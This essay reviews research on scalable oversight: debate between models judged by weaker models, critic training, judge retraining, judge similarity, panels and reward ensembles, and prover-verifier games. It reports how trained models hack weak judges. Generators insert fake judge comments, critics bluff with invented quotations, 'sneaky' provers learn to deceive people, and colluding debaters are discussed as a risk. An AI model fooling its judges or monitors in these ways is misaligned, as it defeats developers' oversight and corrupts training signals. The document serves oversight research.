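*When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal gives an example from a programming contest. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, where a node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, when every other node hangs directly from the root. The proposed program ruled out only totals below *n*. A judge working alone retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. A critic then pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case: with three nodes, the program would not rule out a total of 3, although the minimum is 5. The judge could check this case without being good at programming contests,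 and after working through it, rejected the program.

Having the judge check only the step a critic disputes can reduce wrongful rejections, but not if the critic can predict the judge's mistakes. Suppose a correct solution has 20 steps, and the judge wrongly rejects a sound step 3% of the time, independently of the others. If the judge examines every step, it accepts the solution with probability 0.97²⁰, or 54%. If it examines one step picked at random, it accepts the solution 97% of the time. But a critic arguing against the solution won't pick at random. In 46% of correct solutions, the judge would reject at least one sound step, and a critic that can predict these mistakes will point to one. The judge then accepts only 54% of correct solutions, the same as if it had examined every step.

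### When the judge can't see the evidence

The first clear success with language models came from a test in which the judge lacked information. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used two-choice questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. Only the debaters could read the story. Each debater argued for one answer over three rounds, and a tool checked whether its quotations came from the story. In consultancy, the researchers told the model to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

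| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language-model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered much of the accuracy the judge lost when it couldn't read the story.

Khan and colleagues then made the arguments more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions and keeping the one that a separate model scored as most likely to persuade the judge. This made judges more accurate in debate, because debaters improved more when defending the right answer. But it made judges less accurate in consultancy, where nobody argues the other side, because consultants improved more when defending the wrong answer.

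People judged the debates cautiously. When Khan and colleagues counted only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Letting people question the debaters didn't help. When people chose the wrong answer, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

These results depend on the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. The main tests also used GPT-4 Turbo as both debater and judge, so the judge was as capable as the debaters and weaker only in what it could read.

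Consultancy was also a weak baseline. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always accepted the consultant's answer would score 50%. A model that chooses its own answer is usually right more than half the time.

### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the gains from debate would last when nothing was hidden from the judge. It used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models judged, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

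Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the results were mixed when compared with a judge answering alone. When the task involved an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except Gemma. When the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest judge, Gemma, and the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro, worse. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to use the arguments, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to gain from debaters no stronger than itself. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems*, which repeated part of the study, similarly found that debate did slightly better than consultancy but rarely beat the judge alone.

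The 2024 study also included a setting closer to ordinary use, in which the stronger model chose which answer to argue for. When the model was a consultant, judges tended to agree with it whether its answer was right or wrong. When a debater argued the other side, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

This trade can be worthwhile even when it lowers the judge's accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the right answer on 84% of the text questions with no hidden article. Suppose a judge reviews those preferred answers and, using invented rates, accepts 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones after consultancy, but 85% and 50% after debate. The judge is then correct 83% of the time with consultancy and 79% with debate. But wrong answers make up 14% of those it accepts with consultancy and 10% with debate. If the accepted answers become training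 data, the share of them that are wrong matters more than the judge's accuracy.

Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, but the effect was weaker than Khan and colleagues found. Extra rounds of argument made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason before deciding either had no effect or made the judge less accurate, possibly because a weak judge's own reasoning led it to ignore the debaters' better arguments.

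None of these debaters had been trained to debate; they only followed prompts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training debaters made the judge more accurate. But it also used a reading-comprehension task, which left open whether debate could help a weaker judge that could see all the evidence.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

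Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) took up that question with newer models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A stronger model wrote an answer to a programming or logic problem. A second copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its view. A weaker judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and marked the answer as correct or incorrect. In the consultancy version, the first model defended its own answer with no critic. No model had to defend an assigned answer, which made consultancy a fairer comparison than in the 2024 experiments. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

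The study measures judges by macro-F1, the plain average of two F1 scores. One is the F1 for right answers that Lin and colleagues used, and the other is its counterpart for wrong answers that the judge rejects. In each case,

F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *m*),

where *h* is the number of answers of that kind that the judge labels correctly and *m* is the total number of its mistakes.

Macro-F1 penalizes a judge that accepts every answer. If 70 of 100 answers are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 70%, but its F1 is 82% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 41%. A judge that accepts 63 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 78%, only 8 points higher, but a macro-F1 of 71%, 30 points higher.

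Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of the five pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, with the figure for consultancy first and the figure for debate second.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checks for itself |
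|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 or +7.3 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The larger Qwen pairing has two figures because debate's gain over consultancy depended on the judge's instructions. Simpler instructions improved the consultancy result and barely changed the debate result, so the smaller figure is safer to rely on.

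Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate at which they rejected right ones stayed about the same. Extra argument alone doesn't explain the benefit, because on the programming problems, judges given two independent consultants still did worse than judges given a debate.

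The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairings benefited from debate. The larger Qwen pairing and the gpt-oss pairing worked on the same programming problems, and in both the stronger model solved about 9 percentage points more of them than the judge did, but debate helped only one of the two judges. The stronger model was better at checking answers than producing them in all five pairings, so that doesn't explain the difference either.

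Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a successful pairing. One is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the answer. Of the two unsuccessful critics, one was slightly worse than its judge and the other was ahead by only 0.7 points of macro-F1.

The judge must also check what the critic says instead of just summarizing it. The gpt-oss judge did less checking after a critic had responded. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when *n* was 0. The judge confidently dismissed the objection after drawing up a table of checks that credited the program with a special rule for 0 that it didn't have.

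Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish either condition. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the results can't show whether one would be enough. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, and two of them were the only pairings tested on logic. The checking rates for programming come from samples of about 20 transcripts for each kind of verdict. A later version of the blog post adds a mathematics task and says more simply that debate helps once the judge is above some threshold of capability. On that reading, the judge's ability matters most, although the critic's lead over the judge matters too.

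The critics in this study were also free to agree, and nothing rewarded them for winning, so they acted more like additional graders than opponents. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly. A weaker judge is worth having only if the critic might mislead it, and this experiment didn't test that. A reader commenting on the post also worried that a critic from the same model family as the judge may miss the same errors.

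In the successful pairings, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. A single critique is therefore an efficient way to improve labels, but only for models that aren't learning from those labels, because a policy in training would have many chances to learn what the judge and critic overlook.

### Training a generator and critic together

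In a 2026 Google DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues tested debate during training, using a fixed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model to judge the stronger Flash policy. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The researchers used an answer key to measure progress, but used it for rewards only in one comparison run.

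The same policy learned to write solutions as a generator and to argue against them as a critic. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If it sided with the generator in six votes, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Both roles could reason privately at length, but the visible critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words.

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The generator learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

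With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but then stayed near its peak. The judge's verdicts also remained about as closely correlated with the truth as before, for much longer than in the runs without a critic. The peak accuracies on new problems were:

- 72.63% with the judge alone
- 74.74% with debate
- 77.30% with the answer key as the reward

Debate therefore gained 74.74 − 72.63 = 2.11 percentage points out of a possible 77.30 − 72.63 = 4.67, so it recovered 45% of the gap.

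That percentage is uncertain because there was only one run with the answer key, and the low end of its 95% interval was 75.85%. If that were the true peak, the same gain would be 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% chance that debate's peak was higher than the baseline's, but note this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent.

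The stable accuracy matters more than the higher peak. Finding the baseline's peak required an answer key, and a developer who had one wouldn't need the judge. Without a key, the developer might train too long and end up well below 72.63%.

But the comparison doesn't hold the amount of training constant. To keep the two roles stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Slower learning could therefore explain some of the delay in hacking. One result suggests it isn't the whole explanation. When they matched generators and critics from different points in training, the generator stopped improving consistently against a given critic after about 40% of the steps. If the generator were slowly learning to fool the judge, its win rate should have kept rising. A run without a critic at the same lower learning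 rate would be a better test.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The generator hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the generator reply to the critic slowed it further. With both, accuracy nearly matched that of the stronger judge with a critic alone.

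This suggests that argument can partly make up for a weak judge. With the original judge, a reply gave no benefit in preliminary runs, probably because the judge's verdicts were already reliable. That may help explain why rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, where the judges checked the critic's claims well without them.

With the critique and the reply, the weakened judge's verdicts deteriorated about as fast as the stronger judge's did with only a critique, but they were less accurate throughout. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the rate of decline matters more than the starting accuracy for keeping the policy accurate, although a poor judge also slows learning.

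### Critics that bluff

The critic's reward didn't depend on telling the truth. In most runs, it was instructed to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. Instructions that asked only for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behavior. Training also overrode instructions to answer incorrectly. When Kenton and colleagues gave the generator such instructions, it soon learned to ignore them and solve the problems, because that earned more reward.

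The critic pointed out genuine gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, for instance by asking whether a number had to be real. Against the weakened judge, it mostly bluffed by making up quotations and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the question, and the judge often believed it.

The word limit kept the critic from overwhelming the judge. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer, the judge favored the longer text, and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They think that in debate training with current models, the critic will resort to hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. But a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error, so the limit could also lead the judge to accept a wrong answer.

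They don't regard a dishonest critic as a failure in itself, as long as right answers still earn more than wrong ones. A developer keeps only the generator's first answer and discards the rest of the debate, so the critic can argue like a lawyer, whether or not its case is just. If the judge accepts a right answer with probability *a* and a wrong answer with probability *b*, then getting a problem right instead of wrong raises the expected reward by *a* − *b*. Some invented figures show how this difference can change.

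| Situation | *a* | *b* | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, generator has learned to persuade | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Critic that sometimes bluffs | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Critic that wins nearly every time | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the judge wrongly rejects 40% of right answers, but the generator still has a strong incentive to answer correctly. In the last row, it has almost no incentive to do so, which could explain the collapse in the runs without a word limit.

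A more honest critic wouldn't necessarily persuade the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded critics using the answer key. A critic that only had to say whether a solution was right learned to do so reasonably well, but one that had to convince the judge of the truth improved slowly. The judge may have limited how much a knowledgeable critic could help, either because it was too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or because it was too reluctant to change its mind.

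### Why other experiments came out differently

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment that trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on the MATH benchmark, also under a weaker judge. The policy's answers became more accurate, but its critic learned to win with baseless objections, and hacking got worse during training. Accuracy and hacking can increase together because a judge that rejects too many right answers can still reward accuracy, as in the second row of the table.

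They attribute the difference mainly to the problems. The Qwen policy could already solve nearly all of the easier MATH problems, and judgments of its solutions were almost always correct at the start. They think this is why the other team weakened the policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In the DeepMind experiment, there was plenty of room to improve at both solving and criticizing. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find, so it has more to gain from inventing some.

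That explanation is plausible, but no experiment has tested it separately from other factors. DeepMind's critics also hacked the judge until the researchers imposed word limits, so the limits could explain as much of the difference as the harder problems do. The two experiments also used different models and training methods.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* raises a different doubt, about whether the critic needs training at all. It simulated training by sampling. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, more than 52,000 texts in all. A weaker judge scored the results. From these scores, the researchers could calculate what would happen if the generator picked the best of several solutions, with or without a critic that picked the best of several critiques.

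On a set of programming problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval made them less accurate without a critic and more accurate with one. Selecting the most effective critiques made almost no difference compared with using ordinary ones. Adding replies improved accuracy on programming and logic puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. On the proofs, giving the generator more room to think helped more than debate did, so debate's benefit there may come from the extra text.

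In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, using a critic that didn't train alongside the generator worked no better than using no critic, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that training both is essential. The results may differ because of how strongly each generator was optimized. Arcadia Alignment's generator chose among at most 20 solutions, which may be too few to find an untrained critic's weaknesses. A policy that trains for many steps can learn what a fixed critic or judge misses. Arcadia Alignment considers this possible and says its results don't settle whether optimizing the critic helps.

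Sampling also can't reveal a trick that works across many questions, because it treats each question separately. DeepMind's results suggest that such tricks matter. When the reward came from the judge, it rose almost as much on new problems as on the training problems. The gap was much larger when the reward came from the answer key. Ways of fooling a judge may therefore carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. Arcadia Alignment's main results come from only 28 questions, its debaters had no private reasoning, and its judge gave a verdict without thinking first. A critic that can't think before it writes may raise several false objections before it finds the real one, and by then the judge may have stopped believing it.

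### When refuting a step doesn't refute the answer

Even an honest critic may not help if the judge has to decide something other than what the critic attacks. In both the DeepMind study and a pilot by Elasky and colleagues, the judge had to decide whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right. But a solution can contain a serious mistake and still reach the right answer. This happened often in the pilot, even on olympiad problems released too recently for the models to have seen in training. Once a critic has shown that a step is wrong, the judge may still have to solve the problem itself to tell whether the answer is wrong too. Having to do so removes much of the advantage of checking a single step, and solving the problem is hardest for a judge that is weaker than the generator.

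Grading each step separately would bring the judge's question closer to the critic's objection. Elasky and colleagues plan to try this on mathematics problems with detailed marking schemes. But research plans and long pieces of writing often have no agreed list of steps, and persuasive objections to them may be harder to tell from sound ones. None of these experiments trained a policy with debate on such tasks, where developers have no answer key.

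Debate also assumes that both sides try to win. If two copies of a model already shared a hidden aim, they could agree to let a bad answer through. Kenton and colleagues therefore recommend starting debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude. After deployment, a developer could then occasionally run full debates between models that had learned to oppose each other, to catch bad behavior.

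## What else keeps a weaker judge reliable as models improve?

Besides adding a critic, developers can retrain the judge, choose one that makes different mistakes from the policy, or combine several judges. They can also train the policy to write answers that a weaker model can check. A remedy that makes a judge more accurate on a fixed set of answers may still fail against a policy trained to exploit that judge, and researchers have tested only some of these remedies against such a policy.

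### Retraining on newer models' answers

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well judges trained on older models' answers evaluate newer models' answers. Nine models each wrote 20 answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems with known solutions. Four older or smaller models got 17–26% of their answers right, and five mostly newer or larger ones got 42–50%. Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer by the same model, so a judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. Judges saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if they picked the right answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

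Singh and colleagues trained three judges on 70,000 pairs from either the weak or the strong group. The table gives results for one of their three training methods, on questions not in the training data. Each cell shows accuracy on weak models' answers, then on strong models' answers.

| Judge | No training | Trained on weak models' answers | Trained on strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8%, 27.8% | 58.5%, 55.3% | 57.6%, 59.3% |
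| Ministral 8B | 33.8%, 29.1% | 56.7%, 53.3% | 58.8%, 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 40.8%, 38.0% | 71.4%, 65.2% | 68.5%, 71.1% |

Across all three methods, judges trained on weak models' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on strong models' answers. Training a new judge on strong models' answers improved accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

The untrained judges also did worse on strong models' answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, so outdated training doesn't fully explain the loss. The average loss was almost the same with and without training (3.6 and 3.5 points). Both sets of answers covered the same questions, so the strong models' answers were probably harder to judge. But judges trained on strong models' answers did better on those than on weak models' answers in eight of nine cases. A judge can therefore learn to recognize a stronger model's mistakes if someone labels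 enough of them.

Updating the old judge takes less training than starting again, but it also improved accuracy less. In Singh and colleagues' published results on new questions, updating gained 3.3 points for the Llama judge, nothing for Ministral and 0.7 for Mistral Small, while fresh judges gained 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. These results don't support their statement that updating nearly removed the advantage of a fresh start for two of the judges.

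New questions could be a bigger problem for a judge than new models. The Mistral Small judge trained on strong models' answers scored 81.3% on new answers to its training questions but 71.1% on new questions. On MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge, judges trained on weak models' answers lost less than two points when judging strong models' answers.

Retraining requires labels for the newer model's answers, which are hardest to get on the tasks where developers most need a judge. Singh and colleagues also used fixed samples and never trained a policy against a judge. Some of Wang's policies fooled a weak judge within a few dozen steps, so a judge updated once per model generation could become unreliable long before training ends.

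### Choosing a judge that makes different mistakes

A judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same answer itself. To measure this kind of overlap, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

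Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. If their accuracies are *a* and *b* and each question has *m* options, it is

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*m* − 1).

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers those where both happen to choose the same wrong option. Two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions have an expected agreement of 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. Here are two invented pairs of such models, each answering 100 questions.

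| | Similar pair | Unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 49 |
| Both wrong, same option | 16 | 3 |
| Both wrong, different options | 4 | 6 |
| Only one right | 20 | 42 |
| Observed agreement | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| CAPA | 0.50 | 0 |

Suppose that one model in each pair is the policy and the other is a judge that accepts any answer matching its own. Both policies make 30 mistakes. The similar judge accepts 16 of them and the unrelated judge accepts 3, although the two judges are equally accurate. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, while this example assumes that the models are completely confident.)

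Goel and colleagues compared 9 judges with 39 models on 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. They measured similarity on the multiple-choice versions, then had the judges mark free-form answers to the same questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Qwen2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and the Llama model 51%.

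Part of that correlation arises because more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a capable judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was 0.60–0.65 for judges with up to 27 billion parameters and 0.35–0.45 for judges with 32 billion or more, so the larger judges were less biased but still biased. The evidence is only correlational because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

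Finding a judge that makes different mistakes from the model it judges may get harder. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Using a judge from another company may therefore provide less protection as models improve, though these models are now old and the test covered only multiple-choice questions.

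CAPA describes the mistakes two models make before training. Goel and colleagues didn't train a policy on a judge's scores, so their results don't show whether a dissimilar judge takes longer to hack. During such training, a policy could learn mistakes that neither model made at first.

### Panels of judges

If judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote of nine would be much more reliable than any one of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. When errors have an average correlation of φ, *k* judges are worth

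*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

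Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. If 52 out of 100 people chose one label and every model chose the other, the formula counts this as a shared error, even though it may only be a difference of opinion. Such items can't explain the whole result, because the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on a test of preferred and rejected answers, where its accuracy was much higher.

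Other panels have done little better. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* was 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Two of its trained judges that differed only in random seed had error correlations of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore reduces shared errors but still leaves many.

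These panels judged fixed answers. If a policy were trained against a panel, the judges' separate mistakes would partly cancel out, so the policy would gain the most reward by exploiting the mistakes they share.

### Averaging reward models during training

Developers can also use the average of several models' scores as the reward, which should help in theory. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy reward is close enough to the gold reward on the starting policy's answers, gains from optimizing the proxy carry over to the gold reward. Averaging brings the proxy closer by canceling out some of the individual models' errors.

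How much closer depends on the correlation between those errors. If each of *k* reward models has an error variance of σ² and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]/*k*.

With four models and a correlation of 0.4, this is 0.55σ², and it stays above 0.4σ² however many models are added. The theorem also measures closeness on the starting policy's answers, so the models could match the gold reward on those answers and still all overrate some answer that the policy rarely writes at first.

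*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters, rewarding it by how strongly four models leaned toward "yes", on average, when evaluating its solutions. One of the four was the policy's own model, and the others were fixed models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

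The reward averaged the logarithms of the four probabilities, so one unconvinced evaluator could lower it sharply. If three evaluators put the probability of "yes" at 0.9 and the fourth at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.29. The policy therefore couldn't earn a high reward by persuading only three of the four. But the panel included the policy's own model, which makes the experiment a weaker test than one with four unrelated evaluators.

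Earlier experiments also found that ensembles of reward models give limited protection against reward hacking. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles of separately pretrained reward models hold up better than ensembles of models that share the same pretraining and differ only in their fine-tuning. Policies still hacked the more varied ensembles, because all their members shared some errors.

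### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

Gao and colleagues' formula predicted that retraining the reward model on new comparisons during training would help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested this, using a gold reward model to provide the labels and measure quality.

Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts diminishing returns. For a fixed total distance *d*, using two stages instead of one adds 0.69β*d* to the gold score, while using four instead of three adds only 0.29β*d*.

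Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was the most robust option, though it limited how much the policy could improve. A policy that continues from the previous round keeps any bad behavior it has learned, and the new reward model has to correct it.

This study tests the remedy under optimization, because each round trained a policy against the current reward model. But a gold model can label as many answers as researchers want, whereas people have limited time and may be fooled themselves. Having people label only the answers on which several reward models disagree may not save work. In an earlier experiment described by *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, choosing answers this way was no better than choosing them at random. Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the reward models share.

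### Training the stronger model to be checkable

Rewarding a policy only for correct answers creates no incentive to explain them in a way a weaker model can follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the opening portions of 12 stronger models' reasoning and tested how often the small models could reach the right answer from there. The most accurate of the 12, gpt-oss-120b, ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped the small models, while Kimi K2 Thinking, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first.

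Overall, accuracy and helpfulness correlated at −0.39. Twelve models are too few to establish a general trend, and Kimi's result shows that a capable model can still be easy to follow. Helpfulness to small models partly predicted whether weak monitors could check the reasoning in mathematics and logic, but it was a weaker predictor for questions that depended on facts.

*Prover-verifier games* train a model to produce solutions that are easier to check. The best-known version is in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A large "prover" solves grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller "verifier" scores its solutions. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when its role is "helpful" and with wrong solutions when its role is "sneaky".

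Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones using an answer key. The prover then trains against that verifier in both roles, helpful and sneaky. In the next round, a new verifier trains on solutions from all the earlier provers, including solutions that fooled earlier verifiers, and the prover restarts from its original version. Ideally, the helpful prover eventually writes solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover can no longer imitate them while giving a wrong answer.

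Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues then trained separate attackers with three different reward schemes. When the verifier had 1% of the prover's computing power and had trained beyond the initial round, no attacker found an exploit within 8,000 steps. When it had 0.1%, attackers trained with two of the three schemes kept succeeding until round four. This is unusually direct evidence that a much weaker judge can become resistant to policies trained to fool it, although they say their attacks were far from complete.

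Training went poorly with both the smallest and the largest verifiers. When the verifier had 0.01% of the prover's computing power, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, which fits the concern about similar judges. They also note that poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures.

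In a simpler version without roles, the policy tried only to maximize the verifier's score, and each new verifier trained on the policy's answers. Overoptimization generally took longer to appear in later rounds, and verifiers with 0.3–1% of the policy's computing power benefited most. But people became no better at checking the solutions. In the game with two roles, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as training progressed. In a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot. The method therefore also produces a model that is better at deceiving people, and a developer would have to keep that model out of use.

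Making solutions checkable also lowered accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. However, that model's solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. A sneaky translator tried to pass off wrong answers as correct. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary prover may have scored low partly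 because it could not reason before writing its solution.

The sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which is some evidence that the verifier was becoming harder to fool. But Kim and Lee reported only two rounds, used small models from 2023 and 2024, and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation also needn't reflect how the solver reached its answer, so it could help a judge decide whether the answer is right without helping a monitor find out why the solver chose it.

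Both versions of the game need an answer key to train the verifier and reward the prover. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained this way on problems with known answers will also write checkable solutions when the answers aren't known, but they trained on only one kind of problem and didn't test this.
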